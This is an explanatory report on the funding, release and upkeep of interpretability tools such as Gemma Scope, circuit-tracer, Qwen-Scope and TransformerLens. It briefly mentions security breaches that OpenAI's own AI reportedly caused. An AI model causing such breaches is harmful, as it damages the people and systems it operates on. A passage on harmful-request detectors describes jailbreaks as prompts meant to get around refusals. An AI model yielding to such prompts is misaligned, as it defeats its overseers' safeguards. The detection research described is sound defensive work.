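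Storage looks even more expensive, at $450,000 a month for 22,500 terabytes, assuming $20 per terabyte per month. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them, but that probably would not hold for an outsider. For one place in Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens fill about 110 terabytes, which would cost $2,200 a month to store. Recomputing them would take about 300 hours on an A100 and cost $600.

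An outsider could skip most of the storage by training SAEs while the model runs, as EleutherAI's sparsify does. Running Gemma 2 9B once for each of its 42 layers, and training all of a layer's SAEs together, would add about $25,000 to the cost. Google's researchers stored the activations partly so they could change a setting and retrain whenever they liked.

Known grants to Neuronpedia, SAELens and their developers totaled about $264,000 through late 2024. Reproducing Gemma Scope could have cost at least that much, excluding salaries. Open Philanthropy's $2.6 million grant to EleutherAI could have paid for a copy, but the copy would have taken a large share of the four-year budget.

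Individuals could produce less ambitious sets. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes a release that used leftover computing from the MATS training programme. The release covers the residual stream at every layer of three Gemma models. Each SAE was trained on 750 million tokens, less than a fifth of Google's minimum.

### What Google left to others

Google published the trained parameters under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. It also wrote a tutorial and released Mishax, a library for reading activations from Gemma models. But researchers can't tell from the parameters alone what a given latent responds to. They mostly look that up on Neuronpedia, which also hosts the public demonstration. Google DeepMind (2024) thanked Johnny Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges for their help when it announced the suite. Decode asked donors on Manifund to pay for the computing that the dashboards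 required.

The same division of labour continued with Gemma Scope 2. Google had finished the parameters by December 2025, but Neuronpedia was still uploading dashboards and labels in late January, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). By then Neuronpedia's pages covered more than 64 million latents across ten models. At the prices EleutherAI reported for Delphi, labelling that many latents would cost about $13,000, and checking all the labels by fuzzing about $430,000. It is unclear whether Google paid for any of Neuronpedia's work.

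The instructions in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* direct users to load the files with SAELens. Much of the teaching also happens outside Google, since ARENA planned to replace the Gemma Scope SAEs in its course material with those from Gemma Scope 2. Callum McDougall, who helped create ARENA, did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2 and is the only person listed as a contact in the instructions.

Google also decides which models it releases SAEs for, and so far it has chosen its own. It announced Gemma Scope on the same day as a new model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, a post that Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) wrote with a product manager. The free suite gives researchers a reason to study Gemma instead of Llama or Qwen, which is useful to Google and may also help researchers compare results. But researchers studying another company's model have to get SAEs elsewhere.

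### Why DeepMind turned away from SAE research

In early 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to train SAEs on larger models and to understand SAEs better. On 26 March 2025, eight months after releasing Gemma Scope, the team announced that it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explain that they had looked for a practical task on which SAEs would beat simpler methods.

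The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The researchers fit the weights using prompts already marked harmful or harmless. A probe on Gemma 2 9B has about 3,600 weights, while a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents for the same model has about 940 million parameters.

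Smith and colleagues trained their probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets. They included jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and kept some for the test. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for instance by asking the model only to repeat the text in capital letters. A method that only spotted alarming words would fail on these altered requests.

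The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector based on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 latents did well on examples like those in training but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations were also significantly worse on the unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information needed for the task.

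The comparison gives probes an advantage, because they learn from labelled examples of what they have to detect. SAEs learn without labels and could in principle reveal something nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues found them helpful for this, using the latents to discover that some prompts in one dataset ended in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find such problems and got similar results with simpler methods.

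The team said its own experiment alone would not have changed its plans. Disappointing results from other groups, which had tried using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, also influenced it. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them, though it still expected them to help people investigate puzzling behaviour.

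Within a year of releasing Gemma Scope, Google published results from its own research even though they made the release look less valuable. A donor who had paid for an equivalent release would have faced the same risk, which Google could absorb more easily than a small fund could.

### A larger suite anyway

Nine months later, the same team released Gemma Scope 2. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it acknowledged that it had deprioritised basic research on SAEs but hoped the suite would still be useful to others. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) add that other researchers had done good work with the original suite and that more people were using SAEs to trace how models reach their answers. The team was still interested in such uses, but less interested in designing new kinds of SAE.

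| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| SAEs for chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every layer of all five sizes |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Activations stored | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |

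Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports more than a trillion trained parameters in total. Storing 110 petabytes at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $2.2 million a month. Google may not have kept all of the data at once, and an outsider could avoid much of the storage.

Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent found at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Anthropic uses them for attribution graphs. In the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, ordinary transcoders need 26 sets of output weights, but a cross-layer transcoder needs 351, because each layer needs one set for its own output and one for each later layer's. Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. To save computing, it started them from transcoders it had already trained for single layers and used code that skips inactive latents.

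Some of the disappointing results from March helped improve the suite. For the chat models, the team took SAEs trained on ordinary text and trained them further on real conversations, which Smith and colleagues had found worked as well as training from scratch. The team also used Matryoshka training, in which the SAE has to rebuild the activation from a small group of latents before it can use the rest. This encourages the small group to learn broad concepts. Without it, a latent for animals may stay inactive when the text mentions a cat, because a more specific latent activates instead.

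McDougall and colleagues found the engineering harder than for the first Gemma Scope suite, because the new suite was larger and models that span several layers are difficult to train and test. But they could adapt the first suite's training code, and one person did most of the work, so Google probably did not have to put most of the team back on SAEs. That may have made the decision easier than one would expect from the March 2025 announcement.

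### What outsiders did with the suites

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) is a good example of research that would have been difficult without a free suite. Ruhaan Chopra, an independent researcher, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests, to see what changed inside the model. Chopra used nine ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 and took the labels for their latents from Neuronpedia.

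Chopra compared activations before and after training with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between the raw activations stayed at 0.96 or above. But after training on a reasoning task, the similarity between the SAE's latents at layer 22 fell to 0.557. Chopra takes this as evidence that training rewrote specific concepts. The drop might partly come from the SAE itself, however, because a small change in an activation can push a latent below its threshold and switch it off.

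Outsiders have also checked Google's work. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan reported a problem with the usual way of scoring SAEs. Language models often produce a few activations that are vastly larger than the rest, so most of the variation in a layer's activations can lie along one direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction well will score well even if it reproduces everything else poorly.

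Let *w* be the share of the variation that lies along the main direction. Then

$$\text{reported error} = w \times \text{error along it} + (1 - w) \times \text{error elsewhere}$$

SAEs usually have almost no error along the main direction, so the error elsewhere is about the reported error divided by 1 − *w*. In an extreme case, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the main direction.

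For Gemma Scope 2, the error on the remaining variation was typically about 2.1 times the reported error, so an SAE with a reported error of 10% would miss about 21% of that variation. For the original Gemma Scope, the ratio was close to 1. A user who relied on the usual score would be too confident in Gemma Scope 2, but it isn't necessarily worse than the original, because the ratio doesn't measure the size of the error.

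Delisle and Tan also found that the latents that seemed most important to a model often depended on the random starting point of SAE training. When they trained several SAEs on GPT-2 from different starting points, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents in one had no match in another. In their SAEs for the two Gemma 2 models, however, 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred. They trained on only 5 million tokens, far fewer than Google, so these figures may not carry over to Google's suites. Google has released some Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with several random starting points, which other researchers could use to test directly whether the top latents recur.

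The simplest remedy is to ignore the few latents that point along the main direction when ranking the others, which doesn't require retraining the SAE. Delisle and Tan had help from Amazon computing credits, and some of their evaluations took less than half an hour per model. Checking a company's release can be far cheaper than producing it, if the company publishes the parameters.

### No Google suite for Gemma 4, but several from volunteers

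On 3 June 2026, Google added a model that can run on a laptop to the Gemma 4 family (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). Gemma Scope does not seem to cover any Gemma 4 model, since Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation covered only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 in August 2026. Google may still release a version for Gemma 4, as Gemma Scope 2 came out about nine months after Gemma 3.

Others have filled part of the gap. Neuronpedia lists a June 2026 set by David Chanin, who maintains SAELens. The set includes SAEs for the 31-billion-parameter model and for three layers of the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Adam Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* provides SAEs for all 60 layers of the 31B model, with labels for 50 latents per layer. Shaw used EleutherAI's sparsify to train *gemma-loupe* (2026), which covers all 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B.

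Shaw used a billion tokens and 49,152 latents per layer. At the A100 speed and price assumed for Gemma Scope, the final training would have cost about $200, or perhaps several times that with less efficient code. So a volunteer can now produce a basic set of SAEs for a small model with free software and very little money. Google used well over a thousand times as much computation for Gemma Scope because it trained SAEs for longer, on larger models, at three places per layer and in many versions.

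The E4B set also shows how much a user may have to repair. Chanin's team trained it on the base model, which continues text, not on the chat version. Andrew Tawfeek tested the SAEs on the chat model (*SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it*, 2026) and found that at one layer their error was about 1,000 times the error from always guessing the average activation. Tawfeek then trained them for another 25 million tokens, a fortieth of the original amount, after which they explained between 81% and 87% of the variation.

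Tawfeek could do this because Decode had published its SAEs and their training settings. The repair covers three layers of one model, while Gemma Scope 2 came with chat versions for every layer of five models. Drawing attribution graphs for Gemma 4 would also require transcoders, which none of these volunteer sets includes.

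## Anthropic, Alibaba and Goodfire: what companies release and what they keep

Google's SAEs are useful to outsiders because anyone can download Gemma. Anthropic keeps the parameters of its Claude models private, so nobody else could use SAEs trained on Claude. It has instead published methods from its research, along with versions that work on other companies' open-weight models. Alibaba released SAEs for its Qwen models in April 2026, much as Google had for Gemma, but promotes them mainly as a way to build better models. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has given away some trained SAEs but not the platform its customers pay for.

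### How circuit-tracer draws an attribution graph

Anthropic's researchers had already used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers when the company released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025. The library draws the same kind of graph for open-weight models. It needs a transcoder for the MLP in every layer. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, the process goes roughly like this:

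1. Run the prompt through the model and record which latents are active. If a transcoder doesn't reproduce its MLP's output exactly, add the difference to the graph as an "error node".
2. Hold the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, at the values they had on this prompt. The input to each latent is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, error nodes and the words of the prompt.
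3. Work backwards from one latent to find how much each earlier item contributed to it.
4. Repeat this for other latents and for the most likely next tokens. The library stops at ten tokens, or sooner if fewer cover 95% of the probability.
5. Remove the weakest items and connections, because the full graph is too dense to read.

The contribution of an earlier latent *s* to a later latent *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \, (w_s \cdot g_t)$$

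Here *z* is how strongly *s* is active, *w* is the vector that *s* adds to the model's activations, and *g* measures how much each number in that vector affects the input to *t*. If *z* were 5 and the product in brackets were 0.4, *s* would contribute 2. One backward pass gives the contributions of every earlier item. An older method switched off latents one at a time and reran the model for each.

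Hanna and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained latents for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", as Anthropic had found in its own models. To check whether these latents affected the answer, the researchers reversed them and strengthened latents for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

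Because step 2 holds attention fixed, the graphs can't show why the model attended to the word "Dallas". Large error nodes can hide important steps. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and a person has to group and name the latents by hand.

### Two fellows and a lot of borrowed parts

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship programme. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had worked on the original method, mentored them. Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges of Decode Research led the work of adding the library to Neuronpedia.

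The release relied heavily on work that others had paid for. By default, circuit-tracer runs models through TransformerLens, which small grants had kept going. Its first Gemma graphs used Google's transcoders from Gemma Scope. The fellows trained further transcoders, including sets for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic supplied the method, the mentors and the fellowship. Because it didn't also have to build a model library and a website, it probably got a finished tool much sooner.

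Two weeks after the release, Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that people had made almost 5,000 graphs. Neuronpedia also accepts graphs made with other software, and researchers from Goodfire and EleutherAI had already uploaded some.

Visitors can look at Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same site, but they can't make new ones, because that would require access to Claude's activations. Outsiders can therefore test whether the method works on Gemma, but they can't check most of what Anthropic reports about Claude.

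Relying on TransformerLens limited which models circuit-tracer could run, so Hanna and Piotrowski also made it work with nnsight, with help from three people on the nnsight team. By November 2025 this version could run any language model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, although it was experimental, slower and used more GPU memory. Users still need transcoders for every layer, and nobody has trained these for most models, which is now a bigger obstacle than the code.

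Anthropic gave a safety reason for the release, citing a warning by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people's understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities. It said it hoped others would use the tools to study models and would also improve the tools.

### Newer methods that produce words

Attribution graphs take some skill to read. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers published two methods that produce results in words, and both are available on Neuronpedia.

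A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, so the design resembles an SAE with a few sentences in place of the list of active latents.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warn that the descriptions can be wrong and ask readers to help by designing reliable tests. The errors are perhaps unsurprising, since the training mostly tests whether the second model can use a description, and a false detail may not prevent that.

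Anthropic released a library for training these pairs, along with trained pairs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia runs both pairs and allows each user 120 requests an hour. Decode's team found, more or less by accident, that the first model in a pair could sometimes label SAE latents, which might be cheaper than using a leading commercial model. Lin and Chanin say they have no idea why this works.

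At least one outsider, Andy Xu, has used the release to train a pair for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Neuronpedia, the pair works surprisingly well on simple concepts, but Decode's team could not use it to reproduce more complex results, such as showing a model planning ahead in a poem.

The Jacobian lens followed in July. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens presumably uses one to turn an activation into a ranked list of words. Neuronpedia demonstrates it by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" tops the lens's list before the answer appears. Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that models have something like a mental workspace for such intermediate steps.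 Users can also swap one concept for another and see whether the answer changes.

Someone has to fit a lens to each model, but this seems to take far less work than training transcoders. Within a week of the launch, Neuronpedia had added ten models to its demonstration, and it offered ready-made lenses for 36, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. If methods like this replace transcoders for some purposes, outsiders will depend less on a company's willingness to pay for large training runs, but they still won't be able to use either method on Claude.

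### Qwen-Scope as a tool for model builders

On 30 April, Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2026), announced Qwen-Scope, a set of 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters. The SAEs cover every layer, but only the residual stream. Only one of the seven models is a chat version.

The release was much cheaper to train than its size suggests. Two SAEs for each of 272 layers makes 544, with roughly 250 billion parameters in total. Alibaba Cloud gives the amount of training text as half a billion tokens, an eighth of Google's minimum for Gemma Scope. If each SAE saw that text once, the computation comes to

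$$6 \times 250\text{ billion} \times 0.5\text{ billion} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

That is just over 1% of the estimate for Gemma Scope. At the A100 speed and price assumed in that estimate, it would cost about $3,300, excluding staff, experiments and running the models. A small grant could have paid for that, but an outsider could not have bought the text, which Alibaba took from the models' training data.

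Others have since supplied some of what Alibaba left out. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. These SAEs were trained on a public dataset and also cover attention and MLP outputs.

In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the developers argue that researchers mostly use SAEs to describe models after the fact and could use them to improve models instead. They propose four uses:

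- Steering: a developer can weaken a latent for Chinese text, for example, to stop Chinese words from appearing in an English reply.
- Evaluation: a developer can compare tests by the latents that their questions activate. About 63% of the latents active on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were also active on the harder MATH set, so someone who already uses MATH might drop GSM8K.
- Data: latents can help pick out toxic text, or show which safety topics are missing from a set of training examples.
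- Training: a developer can use latents to discourage a fault, such as switching languages or repeating the same text endlessly.

The results on language switching are the easiest to judge. The team found latents that are active mainly on Chinese text, and saw that they grew stronger shortly before a model slipped into Chinese by mistake. It then added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \times \text{excess activity of the Chinese latents}$$

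The excess is the amount above those latents' average level for that language. The team did the same for Russian and Korean. The table shows how often replies contained the unwanted language after training on 210,000 examples.

| Model and training | Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary | 0.81% | 0.19% | 0.36% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with SAE term | 0.22% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
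| Qwen3 8B, ordinary | 0.96% | 0.16% | 0.43% |
| Qwen3 8B, with SAE term | 0.66% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The method clearly helped the smaller model, but for the larger one it was only slightly better at preventing Chinese than a rival method, SFT+Penalty, which reached 0.70%. The larger model's scores on seven other tests changed by −2.9 to +2.4 points, so the side effects look small but may not be zero.

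Alibaba Cloud's claim that Qwen-Scope makes training data about 15 times as efficient deserves more caution. It seems to come from a safety experiment in which 4,000 ordinary examples plus 4,000 written to activate missing latents gave 77.75% accuracy, while 120,000 ordinary examples gave 78.75%. But 40,000 ordinary examples gave 70.25%, less than the 71.75% from 8,000. When accuracy doesn't rise steadily with more data, a ratio based on two results is not very informative.

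None of this quite contradicts Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs, since an SAE can be useful to a developer without being the best tool for detecting harmful requests. Alibaba's developers were also interested for a different reason. They say interpretability could help drive improvements in models, and they hope other people will find further uses for the SAEs.

The terms of use don't suit this purpose well. On the model card for one of the largest sets, Qwen lists a custom licence and adds a caution that forbids using the tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to produce content that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission, and the project's owner decides what the rules mean. A company that wanted to copy the language-switching experiment for its own product could reasonably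 wonder whether that counts as interference. Gemma Scope's licence avoids this uncertainty because it requires only credit.

### What Goodfire gives away and what it sells

Goodfire's first widely available product was Ember, a hosted service for reading and steering Llama models. At launch, Goodfire promised to release the SAEs behind it within weeks. It released them on 10 January 2025, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and said they were the same SAEs that powered the paid service.

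However, the SAE for the 70B model covers only one of 80 layers. Goodfire also removed latents it considered harmful, many of them linked to graphic descriptions of crime. Together, the removed latents and those that were never active made up about 30% of the total for the smaller model and 3.5% for the larger one. If the public files lack the same latents, they are less useful for studying how a model represents dangerous requests.

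By early 2026 Goodfire was working on a much larger scale. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company's engineers collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Processing three billion tokens at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year, so they modified SGLang, a free program for running large models quickly.

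Programs like SGLang run fast by splitting long texts and mixing pieces from different texts, which makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word. The engineers had the model process finished texts, which is much faster than having it generate new ones. They copied activations from a point in one layer where the eight GPUs had already combined their results. A separate process moved the copies to disk while the model kept running, and another sorted them back into the original texts.

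The modified program handled 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-GPU machine, so ten machines needed about six hours. That is about 480 GPU-hours, or $1,440 at $3 per GPU-hour. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week, which would cost around $40,000 at that rate. The engineers then trained an SAE on the 33 terabytes of activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning as it ran.

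Goodfire explained the design in enough detail for a skilled engineer to imitate it, but did not offer the modified program, the activations or the SAE for download. The program would have been the most useful of these to share, since it would make each later run cheaper for everyone. Public software does some of the same things. nnsight had supported vLLM, a similar program, since December 2025, and Decode released its own engine in August 2026.

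Customers pay for access to Goodfire's staff and platform. The company calls the current version of the platform a "model design environment". It uses the platform for its own research and deploys it with customers to change how their models behave, monitor them, or look for scientific discoveries inside them. Goodfire names the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners.

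Investors have put far more into Goodfire than any funder has put into the free tools. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* came out in April 2025, less than a year after the company began. Anthropic was among the investors, and Amodei called interpretability research one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The two rounds total about 75 times Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI.

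Goodfire says it wants to make AI safe and that it released Ember partly to speed up alignment research. It is also looking for customers and staff, and its account of the Kimi work ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. A detailed technical post can help with recruiting even if the company doesn't release any code with it.

A new owner could keep more of Goodfire's work private. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while trying to understand security breaches that OpenAI's own AI had caused, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

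### Who looks after a company's release

Trained parameters need few repairs, because the model they belong to doesn't change. They mostly need software that can load them and a website that explains their latents, and the companies have largely left both to others. David Chanin added support for Qwen-Scope to SAELens, and by May 2026 Neuronpedia had published pages for one layer in each of three Qwen3.5 models. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B was added to Neuronpedia at users' request in the autumn of 2025, about ten months after its release.

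Code such as circuit-tracer needs regular maintenance, but neither Anthropic's announcement of circuit-tracer nor Alibaba's announcement of Qwen-Scope promised upkeep or support for later models. Hanna and colleagues hoped that a community of contributors would keep circuit-tracer up to date. More than a year after circuit-tracer's release, Neuronpedia was still thanking Hanna personally for maintaining it. The paper lists his affiliation as the University of Amsterdam, and it is unclear whether anyone pays him for the maintenance.

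The companies' plans give some hint of what they will maintain. If Alibaba's developers really use SAEs in model development, they have a reason to train new ones for the next Qwen models, though they could do that without publishing them. Goodfire has to maintain its platform as long as customers pay for it, but it gains less from updating an SAE for a 2024 Llama model.

A successful release can also slow down the people who host it. Two weeks after circuit-tracer came out, volunteers' changes to Neuronpedia were waiting for review because Lin's team had been busy with the graphs, and he apologised to them. Anthropic later became one of the site's supporters, and its support may have covered some of that work.

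## How upkeep is paid for and what happens when a grant ends

The grants with a known end date have ended or will end by April 2028. The table compares the main tools. The sums include only public amounts, and some of them also paid for research.

| Tool | Main payers | Known sum | What it bought | End date | Who repairs it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | LTFF, Manifund donors | $153,000 to $170,000 | A maintainer's time | End of 2025 | Jonah Larson; pay unknown |
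| SAELens and Neuronpedia | Survival and Flourishing Fund, LTFF, Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and others | $264,000, plus five unknown amounts | Developers' living costs, servers | Unknown | David Chanin (SAELens); Johnny Lin's team (Neuronpedia) |
| sparsify and Delphi | Open Philanthropy | $2.6 million | Salaries for research and software | November 2027 | Probably EleutherAI's interpretability team of three |
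| nnsight and NDIF | NSF | $9 million | Engineers, training, a computing service | April 2028 | NDIF's three software engineers |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Trained SAEs and transcoders | None; one-off releases | Unknown; the files need few repairs |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic | Unknown | Two fellows' time, mentoring | Unknown | Michael Hanna; pay unknown |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Unknown | Trained SAEs | None; one-off release | Unknown; the files need few repairs |

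The recorded maintainer grants for TransformerLens and Bryce Meyer's 2025 appeal total at most $170,000, assuming the appeal raised all of the $30,000 he asked for. That is about 2% of NDIF's $9 million award. But NDIF's award also covers training and a computing service, so the gap in spending on maintenance alone must be smaller.

TransformerLens also seems to have had a gap between grants. Longterm Wiki, a third-party database, lists LTFF's $90,000 grant of April 2024 as a *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens*. That stipend would have run out around April 2025, and the database dates Meyer's appeal, listed as "Bridge Funding", to July, so he may have gone about three months without a grant in the middle of the redesign. The same gap would have done more harm to a hosted service like Neuronpedia.

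### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

LTFF supplied most of the known funding for TransformerLens. On 11 August 2026, LTFF's managers announced that they were closing the fund, and EA Funds launched a successor the same day (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of a little over $40,000 each.

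The fund still had about $3.7 million, so it did not close for lack of money. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers had other work they thought more valuable. LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations and made grants on the side. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers tend to lose touch with technical work and find it hard to back promising ideas that others overlook. But making large numbers of small grants requires dedicated staff, and LTFF's managers were part-time. LTFF had also become less unusual since 2017, when few other funders made grants in AI safety.

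Parikh's remaining reason concerns LTFF's unusual grants, including grants to individuals instead of organisations. These created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Parikh says many of them also took a disproportionate amount of time, and that he began to limit what he would consider. This matters for tools like TransformerLens because Meyer had no organisation behind him and needed a grant made to him as an individual. Decode receives its money through a fiscal sponsor, and a future TransformerLens maintainer could probably do the same.

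Parikh's announcement covers applicants but not people partway through a grant. LTFF had presumably set aside the money it promised them, so they should still receive it, but they will have to look elsewhere for a renewal. About $2.8 million of the balance is for existing applications and other projects within LTFF's scope, and about $0.9 million is for the successor fund. Giving What We Can expected LTFF to allocate the last of its money in late 2026 (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Another fund for reducing catastrophic risks, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, is also closing.

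Much of the $2.8 million will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers. LTFF forwarded applications to it if the applicants had agreed to share them. The platform accepts applications from individuals and uses the same process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months.

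When several funders on the platform want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one were giving $10 million and another $2 million, they would pay $75,000 and $15,000 towards a $90,000 stipend. This could help shared tools, because a funder has less to gain by waiting for someone else to pay. But a maintainer would still have to compete with new research in every round.

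### A successor for new projects

The new Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and a seed grant of about $1 million from LTFF's balance. The seed grant would pay for about 11 stipends of the size Meyer received in 2024. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000, which would suit a library with one maintainer.

The fund is less suited to such a library because it supports individuals and new organisations that are starting something, and existing organisations with a new project. It also covers "infrastructure, such as field-building", but this seems to mean activities that help people enter and work in the field, not software. EA Funds neither offers to pay for software upkeep nor rules it out.

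EA Funds expects fortunes made in AI to bring in far more donations, and cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. It thinks the field has too few organisations to use its share of that money, so it wants to help people start new ones. It leaves established organisations to larger funders.

TransformerLens fits neither group. It is four years old but has never become the kind of organisation that larger funders support. A maintainer could apply for money for a redesign, which is a new project, but might struggle to get paid for the following year of bug fixes. If the fund succeeds in starting many new projects, some of their tools will need the same kind of support a few years later.

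Other funders in the field have similar preferences. Manifund (2025) says its regrants seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million for up to three years in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, which is more than TransformerLens is known to have received in total. But the call was for new methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models, so a maintainer would have had to propose research. The most likely source of money for upkeep is still general support like that recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund for Decode, although renewal isn't promised.

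### What coding agents make cheaper

The lack of a dedicated funder would matter less if upkeep became very cheap. AI coding agents already do some of the work. In April 2026, Larson was developing a tool that would give Claude the Hugging Face identifier of a new architecture and have it draft a TransformerLens adapter for a contributor to finish. Larson hopes to automate the whole job eventually. Lin and his team at Neuronpedia used AI assistance for all of interp-engine.

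Neither project has published how many hours the agents saved. It is easier to see which jobs they leave behind.

One upkeep task is checking that the numbers are right. TransformerLens publishes the results of its adapter tests, but the number of supported models can grow much faster than the number of tested ones. During the beta, Meyer reported "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000 models in an update on Manifund. Checking that the output matches the original model's is also not quite enough. Version 3 runs Hugging Face's own code, so the output could match even if the adapter had put a hook's name on the wrong activation.

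Lin's team plans to repeat its checks of interp-engine periodically and has published the scripts so that others can run them. An agent could do most of this routine work. But when two programs disagree, someone has to find out which one is wrong, and Lin's team found that it can be the older one.

Maintainers may have to spend more time reviewing contributions if AI agents make code faster to write. Suppose an adapter takes a contributor four days to write and the maintainer one day to review. If an agent cuts the writing to half a day, the total work per adapter falls from five days to one and a half. But if contributors then send in four times as many adapters, the maintainer has four days of reviewing instead of one. Many contributors are volunteers, while the maintainer needs a salary, so funders could have to pay more even though each adapter takes less work.

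Code from strangers is especially slow to review. *The Challenges of Transitioning to Peer Production* (Cohoon, Du and Howison) quotes a maintainer who spent several days on 1,500 lines from an outsider whose style did not match the project's. The maintainer said that 100 lines from a co-author would need little work. An agent can follow a project's style more reliably than that outsider did, and can also do some of the reviewing.

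The maintainer still has to decide what to promise the library's users. TransformerLens 3 accepts both old and new names for its hooks so existing experiments keep running. Larson says supporting both takes real maintenance work, and version 4 may drop the old names. Agents may make that decision easier, since users could have them update old experiments in minutes.

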